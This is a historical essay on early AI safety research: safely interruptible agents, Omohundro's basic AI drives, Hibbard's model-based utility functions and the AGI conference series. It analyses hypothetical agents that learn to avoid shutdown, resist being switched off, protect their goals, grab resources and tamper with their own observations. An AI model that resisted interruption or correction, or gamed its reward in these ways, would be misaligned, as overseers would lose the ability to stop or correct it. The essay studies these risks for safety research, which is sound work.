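Almost nothing DeepMind published in these years was formal safety work. When Laurent Orseau, by then at the company, co-wrote a safety paper in 2016, it cited work by Armstrong, by MIRI's researchers and by Orseau himself from before he joined, but no safety paper from DeepMind. Researchers there may have done more safety work than they published. Some complained to Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval before submitting a paper, and DeepMind told him that it proceeded carefully to avoid frightening the public about AGI. But nobody has described an unpublished body of safety theory from that time, and Legg's view that theory had to wait for real systems would be enough to explain why DeepMind published so little of it.

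### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to more than $600 million. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that Google had agreed to create an ethics board as a condition of the deal, and said it had "no idea" what that meant. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what DeepMind was worried about, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity. One machine learning researcher told a reporter that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" because AI was nowhere near needing that sort of attention. Later that year, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* cited a magazine profile suggesting that Hassabis was still assembling the board.

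Three years after the sale, the public knew little more about the ethics board. Hurn (2017), in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, recalled that the board had become known only through a leak to a technology news site. Senior people at DeepMind had since confirmed that it existed, but would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The Guardian had asked both companies several times and received one answer on the record, in January 2016, at the press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Hassabis said "We have convened our ethics board", adding that it was going very well and that its discussions were confidential. This statement from DeepMind's own chief executive is the best public evidence that the board met before 2017.

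Hodson, writing about five years after the sale, makes the board look more like an arrangement about ownership. A person familiar with the deal told him the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before it closed. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, if and when the company created it, under the Ethics Board's control. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer his detailed questions about the agreement. If his sources were right, the board had little to decide in its first years, since there was no AGI to control. A board that included all the founders would also have done more to protect DeepMind from Google than to protect anyone else from DeepMind. None of these reporters found a decision that the board had made.

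In October 2017, DeepMind opened a unit to work on the ethical and social effects of AI. Legassick and Harding (2017) announced it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*.

### A robot that learns to avoid the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong, approached the shutdown button problem through machine learning. The paper drew on all four groups. Orseau was at DeepMind, Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and also a research associate of MIRI, and the last theorem concerns an agent that Hutter had designed with his student Tor Lattimore. FHI announced the paper as joint work with DeepMind, to appear at the peer-reviewed 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

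MIRI's researchers had imagined an agent that already understood its shutdown button and planned around it. Orseau and Armstrong considered a simpler agent that learns by trial and error and may accidentally learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for staying in a warehouse to sort boxes, or 1 for going outside to carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains on the robot, a person has to switch it off and carry it indoors, so it gets 0.

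If the robot counts the interruptions as part of the job, going outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the interruptions teach the robot to stay in, even though its owners want it outside. If it learns as though nobody will interrupt it again, going outside is worth 1 and it goes out. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn in this second way. They note that deleting the interrupted days from its training data is likely to introduce another bias.

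Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward to make up for whatever it lost when the button was pressed. "Safely Interruptible Agents", which he wrote with Orseau, instead leaves the rewards alone and has the interruption override the agent's choice of action. To the agent, this looks like its own decision to do something else for a while.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The function $I$ looks at the history so far and gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether to interrupt, for example 1 when a person has sent the right signal or when the robot is about to drive off a cliff. The policy $\pi^{INT}$ is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or backing away. The number $\theta_t$ is the highest probability with which an interruption may take effect at time $t$. If $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary policy, the policy it actually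 follows is

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The agent obeys the interruption with probability $\theta_t I(h)$ and otherwise carries on. Both $\theta_t$ and $I$ are part of the agent, and their product is the chance that it responds once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. With $\theta_t = 0.9$, a press that sets $I$ to 1 fails one time in ten.

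The stop button is designed to fail sometimes so that the robot can explore. If people always stopped the robot at the same spot, it would never learn what lies beyond that spot and could not improve its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require $\theta_t$, the probability that the button works, to start below 1 and rise towards it, so that in the long run the button works every time.

Their definition of safety is about what the agent has learnt. Take the history $h_{<t}$ that the agent has lived through with all its interruptions. Ask how much reward it would collect from that point on if nobody interrupted it again, and compare this with what the best possible policy $\pi^*$ would collect from the same point. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{INT}$, some choice of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 makes the difference vanish:

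$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \bigl[V^{\pi^*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0.$$

A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time go to zero. The robot that stays indoors fails both versions because, when left alone, it keeps earning 0.6 a day instead of the 1 it could earn.

An agent can fail by being too good at collecting reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a tiny world in which an agent can stay in one room for 0.9 a step, or enter a second room where work pays 1 but people can override it, and an overridden step pays 0. Rewards lose half their value with each step of delay, so staying put is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8. Working without interruption would be worth 2, but once an interruption takes effect at least half the time, the plan that passes through the second room is worth less than 1.75. An agent that correctly maximizes its expected reward therefore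 stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. A safely interruptible agent has to enter the second room anyway, so it must in a sense be wrong about its own future.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after every step it moves one entry of the table some way towards a target. If the step earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the targets are

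$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the agent really takes.

In a simple version of the warehouse example, the robot earns nothing for stepping outside into the yard, where it can carry a box for a reward of 1 or stop for a reward of 0. When it rains, people override the robot and make it stop. This version has no discounting or random exploration, and the quantity of interest is the learning target for the decision to step outside.

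| Weather | What the robot does in the yard | Q-learning | Sarsa | Safe Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Carries a box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | Stops, because people override it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Sarsa's estimate settles near 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, so its robot stays inside. Q-learning's estimate stays at 1. The last column shows Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa. It calculates its target using a next action drawn from the agent's uninterrupted policy, which in the yard means carrying a box, and ignores the action that people forced on the agent.

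They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the stronger sense, and that ordinary Sarsa lacks even the weaker property. The proofs for the two safe algorithms assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo any mistake. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state while interruptions become more reliable. One schedule that allows this has the button work with probability $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state. That probability is 50% on the fourth visit, 90% on the hundredth and 99% on the ten-thousandth.

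*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a later DeepMind paper, points out that Q-learning's immunity to interruption depends on the interruption overriding the agent's action. If a person instead holds the robot still while it tries to carry a box, carrying the box appears to have failed, and Q-learning lowers its estimate of that action's value, as it would for any action with a worse result than expected.

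### An ideal agent that leaves the button alone

These algorithms work only in small environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes, so Orseau and Armstrong also looked for a universal agent with the property. AIXI doesn't qualify because it can stop exploring too early to become as good as the best policy in the long run, which their definition requires.

They used Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent instead. It has a fixed list of every computable environment that involves no chance, and it acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen so far. It also occasionally acts at random for a stretch, and these stretches get longer over time. If the agent settles on a wrong environment and loses reward as a result, some sequence of actions would expose the error. Because it never stops exploring, it eventually performs that sequence without interruption and moves down the list.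 Exploration also becomes rare enough that the average reward lost to it shrinks to zero. The agent is therefore safely interruptible in the weaker sense.

Orseau and Armstrong had to make the agent explore more often than in the original design, because the button's reliability would otherwise have risen as $1 - 1/\log\log t$, which they called unsatisfyingly slow. In their version it rises as $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, which is still very slow. With natural logarithms, it takes about 22,000 steps to reach 90% and more than $10^{43}$ to reach 99%.

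They offered the theorem as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent may resist people who try to shut it down. It refutes the claim that every extremely capable agent must resist. It is much weaker evidence about any particular machine, because the agent in the theorem accepts shutdown only by design. Its model of the world leaves out its own disposition to obey the button. An agent that learnt to predict its own behaviour, as one that reasons about its own program might, could find that disposition and plan around it.

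### Not a kill switch

Orseau and Armstrong wanted to keep a learning agent from acquiring a reason to avoid its off switch or to seek it out, which is harder than fitting the switch. Newspapers described the work as "Google's big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) used the less dramatic phrase "error-tolerant agent designs".

The theorems cover less than readers of the headlines might have expected. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent the correct reward, so the wireheading problem remains. Their guarantees hold in the limit and don't bound what the agent does before then. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky called the paper groundbreaking but treated its subject as only one part of corrigibility. For example, a safely interruptible agent need not repair a broken shutdown button or build the same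 indifference into the programs it writes. Soares and colleagues had considered both problems in 2015.

Indifference also has a practical drawback. The robot that learns as if nobody will interrupt it goes outside every day, and half the time somebody has to fetch it in the rain. Armstrong's utility indifference had the same weakness. Orseau and Armstrong mention a related case they could not handle, a machine that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. Its owners would want it to expect the interruption and finish or put away its work beforehand, which Orseau and Armstrong thought might need a completely different solution.

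They were also unsure whether every kind of learning algorithm can be easily repaired, and singled out policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly and does not necessarily keep a table of values. They did not deal with several agents learning together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addressed that case, in which interrupting one agent can change what the others learn.

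## Who worked on the same problems outside these four groups?

The worry that a capable machine will resist shutdown, which Orseau and Armstrong partly answered with a theorem, goes back to Steve Omohundro, who belonged to none of the four groups. About nine other people outside the groups wrote on reward tampering, goal preservation or machine values in these years, including an emeritus scientist at a space science centre and the head of a Swiss AI laboratory. Most worked alone or in pairs, though several had closer ties to the Singularity Institute or Oxford than their listed affiliations suggest.

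### Why a chess robot would fight for its plug

Omohundro posted his papers on his own website, Self-Aware Systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, argues that a machine with harmless goals can still do harm. He explained this in a ten-minute talk at a workshop after the conference in Memphis in March 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

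A change to the robot's own software affects every game it will ever play, so a good change helps it greatly and a bad one does great harm. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely, work out exactly what its goals are, and remove any contradictions. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles, spending money without ending up anywhere it likes better. According to a theorem in economics, any agent that can't be exploited in this way behaves as if it maximised some utility function, and he expected self-improving machines to end up close to this.

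The robot's harmful behaviour follows from its goal of playing chess. It will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it would play no more chess. It will protect its goals, because it would play less chess if they were changed. More computers and energy would help it play, and its goal places no limits on whom it may take them from. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold, because an intelligent system that gains by changing its code will try to get around them, perhaps by building a second program to make the changes it can't make itself.

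Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its own goals because a visible threat deters attackers, an example he credits to Carl Shulman. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives another exception, a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The step from real machines to perfect utility maximisers is also looser than the rest of the argument, since Omohundro himself said a machine would remove its contradictions only where that took few enough resources.

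In December 2012, Steve Omohundro proposed "Safe-AI Scaffolding" in his Oxford keynote, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, at a conference that FHI organised. Engineers would write formal models of a system's hardware and software and prove that the system is safe. Because such proofs are only as good as the models, the engineers would keep early systems in tightly restricted settings and use them to help design less restricted successors. The proposal resembles MIRI's work on successors, except that people keep control of each step. It also has the weakness that Wei Dai had pointed out in cryptographic proofs.

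Oxford researchers examined Omohundro's forecast as well as his remedy. According to Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his introduction to the papers from that conference, Armstrong and two colleagues tested five famous predictions about AI, including Omohundro's, and judged them poor. The optimistic predictions, which did not include Omohundro's, did worst.

### Would a rational machine be moral?

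Mark Waser, who gave papers at several AGI conferences, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He argued in 2008 that because cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal, "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". The list of papers accepted for AGI-11 includes one on his alternative to Yudkowsky's programme, which he described in the title as "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser than 'Friendly AI'".

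Two researchers at MIRI later built a model in which both claims could be tested. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. The agent acts in every region at each step, and the resources it holds determine which actions are open to it. Its utility is a sum over the regions,

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may borrow resources but gives them back and yields some new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region and would otherwise gather nothing there, adding a cheap lunch never lowers its utility, provided the plan borrows only resources that are not in use elsewhere.

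Suppose an agent values only paperclips in one region, and people live in another. If it leaves the people alone, it can make 10 paperclips. If it covers their region with solar panels, it recovers the energy it spent and has enough left over for 2 more, so it builds the panels. Giving it a preference for leaving the people alone, worth 1 paperclip, would not save them, since 12 is still more than 11.

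The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model will also trade with people, but only while trade gains it more than force would. This is a good reply to Waser if force takes few resources. The model assumes that it does, so the remaining question is how difficult people could make it for a machine to rob them. Waser's view is more plausible for a machine that is only about as powerful as its neighbours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They also concede that the real world has no neat boundaries between regions.

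According to Müller's summary, the Hungarian mathematical linguist András Kornai argued that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine will necessarily come to understand what is moral. Kornai relied on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who had argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to the freedom and well-being that action requires and, to be consistent, must grant the same right to every other agent.

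The argument can be resisted in two places. A machine may find its own freedom useful without regarding it as a right. It may also understand what is moral without being motivated by it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would suggest.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard wrote most of Vis5D and other open-source programs for visualising scientific data, and he was an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin when he wrote much of his work on AI. In 2001 he proposed that relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result as the values of more complex machines. Yudkowsky quotes this proposal in *Magical Categories* and stresses that it came from a published paper, to show that he is not attacking a straw man.

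Hibbard and Yudkowsky were at odds before Yudkowsky's joke about tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, wrote that the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental error by ignoring politics. The institute had predicted in its guidelines that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". When Yudkowsky circulated the smiley-face passage in 2006, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused Hibbard's proposal with a failed neural-network experiment by the US Army. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

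In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard wrote that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He found it absurd to imagine a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a person. This is a fair reply to the example as Yudkowsky told it, but it is weaker against the 2001 design, in which the relatively simple recogniser supplies the values and the more complex machine pursues them. That machine could know that a smiley face is not a happy person and still produce whatever the recogniser scores highest. Training the recogniser on smiley faces would remove only one such loophole.

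Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, made the same point more politely in a long exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard held that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values but denied that this ability would give it the motive to act on them. He said that getting the first superintelligent machine to do both would be like making the first atomic bomb "explode in the shape of an elephant". In his two best papers from this period, Hibbard tried to specify such a motive.

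### Scoring the world instead of the senses

Omohundro had remarked in Memphis that a chess robot will cheat if its goal is to increase the number in its register of games won, but not if its goal refers to the games themselves. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed a way to define the second kind of goal for an agent that has to learn what its world contains. The agent infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model.

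He explains the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness matters to him. He judges their happiness from his mental picture of the house, not from what he sees at that moment, so he has a motive to avoid anything that would make the picture wrong.

One of his two mathematical examples amounts to a guessing game with a coin. The coin is flipped every fourth turn, and the agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the coin's next state. The agent can watch the coin or use a simple delusion box to feed itself a false image of it. If the agent fakes the image for a turn or two and then stops, the old face of the coin reappears. The coin's state must have persisted apart from the image, so the agent learns that the two are separate.

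| What the agent scores | Points per turn if it watches | Points per turn if it fakes the image |
|---|---|---|
| A match with the image | 0.875 | 1 |
| A match with the coin in its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that watches the coin is right on three turns out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent scored on whether its call matches the image can alter the image to match every time. An agent scored on whether its call matches the coin gains nothing by altering the image, and it loses track of the coin and has to guess. Hibbard argues more generally that this second kind of agent scores higher when its estimates are more accurate, and it can't improve them without observing.

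Hibbard acknowledges the argument's limits. He gives two examples but no proof for a broad class of agents, and the argument depends on the world being unpredictable. If the coin changed in a fixed pattern, the agent could learn the pattern and would have no further reason to look, so it would be indifferent to blinding itself. The designer must also describe the thing that matters before the agent has learnt its model. The coin is easy to describe as "the variable that I observe". Hibbard's more realistic example is "John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in a model that nobody designed. If it finds no match, the agent fails or keeps searching.

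### An agent that learns before anything acts

The second paper, Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, addresses a circular problem. A safe AI needs to know human values, but learning them accurately seems to take a powerful AI. Hibbard's solution uses two agents. The first only learns. It takes a record of people's lives and conversations and reports the most probable program that could have produced it. The record is complete before the calculation starts, so the report cannot change it, and the agent makes no predictions about what people will do with the answer. Hibbard proves that the agent therefore does nothing except report accurately.

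The second agent acts in the world and takes its goal from the first agent's model. It shows possible futures to the simulated people in the model, asks each person to score them from 0 to 1, and averages the scores, with extra weight on improvements for those who are worst off. An obvious danger is that the agent might make people easier to please. If it could persuade everybody to enjoy staring at a wall, for example, they might score that future at 1, while people today would give it 0.1. Hibbard has the agent use the scores of a fixed list of people, as they were when it began, so it gains nothing by persuading them or by creating new people who are easily satisfied.

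Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, four years later, also judges its future by its present utility function. In Hibbard's version this has a drawback, because people's values change and new people are born. He thought the second agent should update its goal periodically, but admitted that this carried risks his earlier proof about self-modification did not cover.

Hibbard wrote that he could not prove the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but argued that it would at least not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible score. That holds only if the model of people is right, and the simulated people judge a future from a short visit to it. The first stage has a larger gap. Because the learner may not act, Hibbard has "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" talk to people on its behalf, and he doesn't explain where these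 agents come from.

Hibbard's companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, reflects his earlier profession more clearly. It proposes software that would simulate an AI design and display the futures predicted to satisfy the design's goals, so that designers could explore them and look for dangers. The simulation need not predict the future correctly, as long as it shows what the design is aiming for.

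The institute gave *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its prize for the best safety paper at the 2012 AGI conference. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that people had largely forgotten his paper. He was responding to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn them from human behaviour. Hibbard went through the similarities point by point and took them as vindication, though he didn't claim that Russell had borrowed anything. He also acknowledged as a weakness that his own paper ignored the existing research on inferring goals from behaviour.

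### Guarding, inheriting and proving goals

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, studied how to stop an agent from satisfying its utility function through a shortcut, as a wireheading agent does. He also wrote a more general manifesto with Joshua Fox. In its abstract, reproduced in the post *Three new papers on AI risk*, they dismissed both rights for intelligent machines and attempts to make such machines safe by restricting their behaviour. They called instead for a science of safety engineering, whose products would provably keep their human-friendly values while improving themselves. They shared this goal with MIRI's programme but stated it without the mathematics. They also suggested review boards for AI research, but one reader of the post objected that boards would mostly ensure that someone less careful did the research first.

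Yampolskiy's most useful contribution to the field may have been a survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala, who joined the Singularity Institute's staff in late 2012. They sorted the many proposals for dealing with dangerous AI into measures for society, external constraints on machines, and safe internal design. Müller cites it as the survey to consult.

Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, in St Petersburg, worked with AIXI. Müller describes their approach to machine ethics as having the agent learn values from more "mature" systems instead of pursuing rewards. This replaces the reward channel, the part of AIXI that Ring and Orseau's agents had corrupted. Designers must still decide which systems count as mature, and the agent presumably copies those systems' faults along with their values. An agent that could influence its teachers might also have a reason to do so. Armstrong took up this problem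 in 2015.

Ben Goertzel proposed the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, which he thought might let a machine preserve benevolent goals as it learned and improved itself. As with Everitt and colleagues' theorem about the realistic agent, the result is only as good as the goals the machine starts with. Goertzel helped edit the volume that contained Omohundro's paper, and he accepted that AGI could be an existential risk. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he denied that the institute had shown what its people seemed to believe, that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably lead to disaster. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this claim, so he had to construct one himself before he could criticise it.

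Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. It can even rewrite its utility function, but only if the change is beneficial according to the current one. By 2011, Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink were working on how to implement such machines.

Requiring proof runs into the Löbian obstacle when the new program will also act on proofs. Hibbard raised a simpler doubt about proof-based safety in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He knew of no compelling AI system that worked by logical deduction, while systems that learnt statistically, such as DeepMind's Atari player, clearly worked.

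### How far outside were they?

| Author | Position | Tie to the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Own organisation, Self-Aware Systems | Gave a keynote at FHI's 2012 conference |
| Hibbard | Emeritus scientist, University of Wisconsin | Research associate of the Singularity Institute from 2012 |
| Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | Former visiting fellow of the Singularity Institute |
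| Potapov and Rodionov | St Petersburg | Extended Hutter's AIXI; paper at FHI's conference |
| Waser | Speaker at AGI conferences | Critic of the Singularity Institute |
| Kornai | Hungarian linguist | Paper at FHI's conference |
| Goertzel | AGI researcher and organiser | Critic of the Singularity Institute; paper at FHI's conference |
| Steunebrink and Schmidhuber | IDSIA, Lugano | Hutter's former institute |

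Hibbard is the hardest to place, though "affiliated dissenter" would be a fairer description than "outsider". He was an outsider in 2003, and Yudkowsky used him as a target for criticism in 2006. By the end of 2012 the institute counted both of his AGI conference papers among its associates' publications, and he later listed MIRI as a second affiliation on his book and wrote an article with Muehlhauser. Yet his views had hardly moved towards the institute's. In 2015 he still thought that the best thing it had ever done was to run the Singularity Summits, which it had sold to concentrate on mathematics.

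Most of these authors had no one to continue their work. Hutter had doctoral students who extended his theorems, and MIRI could hire. Schmidhuber also had a laboratory, and he wrote six of the papers accepted for AGI-11 with a total of thirteen co-authors, but only the one with Steunebrink is about Gödel machines. Hibbard was the sole author of both his papers for that conference, and as an emeritus scientist he would not normally have supervised students.

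Omohundro did not need students to spread his argument about basic AI drives, because the other groups adopted it. The EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* entry lists a paper on it that Shulman wrote for the Singularity Institute in 2010. Bostrom refined the argument in 2012, and by 2016 researchers at MIRI, ANU and DeepMind were all proving theorems with Omohundro's claims in mind. His scaffolding proposal had no comparable following among them. Everitt and colleagues also took up Hibbard's proof that an agent need not modify itself, and strengthened it.

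Other ideas reappeared under new names. Hibbard saw Armstrong's "motivated value selection" as one case of a conflict he had been describing between an agent's utility function and the rest of its definition, and Bostrom's "perverse instantiation" as another name for the corrupted reward generator. These overlaps are too general to show that anyone copied anyone else, but they suggest that people who start from an agent maximising a learned goal keep finding the same few faults.

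The idea that morality follows from rationality fared worst, at least in the formal work. The formal papers of 2016 allow an agent to have any utility function, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Waser's claim to refute it.

Hibbard's main concern also had little effect. He told Muehlhauser that he was less worried about an AI that could not learn human values than about one that accurately learned the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everyone else for them. In his book, he imagines a company called Omniscience that gives everyone a talking electronic companion. Its chief executive cannot understand what the central server has learnt about society, and tells it to maximise profits. Most of the period's theorems concern one agent and one utility function, and do not model who owns the agent.

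## Where was the work published, and who reviewed it?

Omohundro, Hibbard, Dewey, Yudkowsky, Ring, Orseau and Everitt worked at different institutions, or at none, but all of them published at the Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a small annual conference that first met in 2008. Each meeting is known by its year, as in AGI-11. Its organizers mostly wanted to build general AI, with safety as a side interest, and they were unusually willing to listen to theorists who wrote about machines that nobody could build.

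### A conference for AI's first ambition

The AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release* (2010) argues that AI researchers should return to the goal the field's founders had in the 1950s, which was to make machines that think as broadly as people do. According to the release, this proved so difficult that most of their successors turned to programs for single tasks, which the conference's organisers called "narrow AI".

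Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company called Novamente, helped organise a small workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. In *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Goertzel, 2007), he presented the first full conference, at the University of Memphis, as a chance to make AGI "a coherent and critical field of research", and said that non-academics were welcome. He posted the announcement to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence that Yudkowsky had started. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at Memphis, chaired the conference and edited its proceedings with Goertzel and Pei Wang of Temple University.

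Universal AI was represented in the AGI conference series early on. Hutter co-edited the 2009 proceedings and chaired the 2010 conference in Lugano, where Schmidhuber was the local chair. Goertzel, Hutter and colleagues advertised the Lugano meeting, with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton as keynote speaker, on the mailing list of the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a well-regarded venue for probabilistic methods. In September 2011 the organisers registered a non-profit, the AGI Society, which still runs the series. As of 2026, Goertzel is its chairman, Wang is vice chairman and Hutter is on the board.

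The AGI conferences considered a paper's relevance to general intelligence as well as its quality. According to the AGI Conference, anonymous reviewers for AGI-11 would assess each paper's quality, and the programme committee would then choose between a talk and a poster partly by how far the paper addressed "a topic of core interest to the AGI community". The AGI-12 organisers went further and said that every paper should contribute specifically to the development of AGI, according to ILLC's *News and Events*. At NIPS, an author usually had to show a better learning method or a theorem about one. A paper about an uncomputable agent with a delusion box had no benchmark to improve on, but it was clearly about general intelligence.

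Talks at the AGI conferences ran in a single track, one after another in the same room. In *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013) called this unusual for an AI conference and thought it helped people learn about methods outside their own training. The single track also meant that a safety theorist spoke to robot designers, logicians and cognitive scientists, but to few specialists who could find a fault in a proof. The organisers noted that the 2013 session on learning had no detailed results on popular methods such as Bayesian learning.

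AAAI, an association of AI researchers, cooperated with the AGI conference series from the start, and the organisers often held the AGI conference alongside a larger one. In 2014, the AAAI and AGI conferences took place in Quebec City within a week of each other. AAAI-14 received 1,406 submissions, a record for that conference, and AGI-14 received 65.

### Nine years of papers

| Year | Place | Submitted | Accepted | Papers on goals, self-modification or control |
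|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Memphis | Not published | 32 full, 9 position, 9 workshop | Omohundro |
| 2009 | Arlington, Virginia | 67 | 33 full, 13 position | None well known |
| 2010 | Lugano | Not published | 41 | Waser |
| 2011 | Mountain View, California | 103 | 28 full, 26 short | Orseau and Ring (two), Dewey, Yudkowsky, Waser |
| 2012 | Oxford | 80 | 34 full | Hibbard (two), Orseau and Ring (two) |
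| 2013 | Beijing | Not published | 23 | None well known |
| 2014 | Quebec City | 65 | 22 full, 8 posters | Fallenstein and Soares, Hibbard, Orseau (two) |
| 2015 | Berlin | 72 | 23 talks, 18 posters | Fallenstein and Soares (two, one with Taylor), Yampolskiy (three), Sezener, Daswani and Leike, Bieger and colleagues |
| 2016 | New York | 67 | 24 full, 2 short, 10 posters | Hutter's group (three), Garrabrant and colleagues, Babcock and colleagues |

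The last column uses a broad definition of safety that includes, for example, Orseau's 2014 papers on agents that can be copied or teleported and Yampolskiy's work on possible kinds of mind. Even so, safety papers made up only about a tenth of the 2011 volume and a fifth of the 2015 one. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which became the best known of them all, appears in AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* as a workshop paper, outside the main programme.

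Acceptance rates at the Artificial General Intelligence conference varied widely. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009) accepted 49% of submissions as full papers for *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. From 2011 Springer published the proceedings, always under the title *Artificial General Intelligence*, and the full-paper rate that year was 27%. It rose to 43% under Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) and was 34% under Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider (2014). Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov (2015) accepted 57% of submissions but gave talks to only 32%. Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016) report 24 full papers from 67 submissions, or 36%. Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013) say only that they chose their 23 papers "from various submissions".

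These editors were often authors too, and some had written on safety. Orseau co-edited the 2014 volume, which contains two of his own papers. Potapov co-edited the next volume, and Steunebrink the one after. This overlap means that papers at AGI were judged by a community that already took the subject seriously, and people who thought it premature would rarely have been asked to review. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it doesn't show that anyone accepted a friend's paper without proper scrutiny.

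### At Google, August 2011

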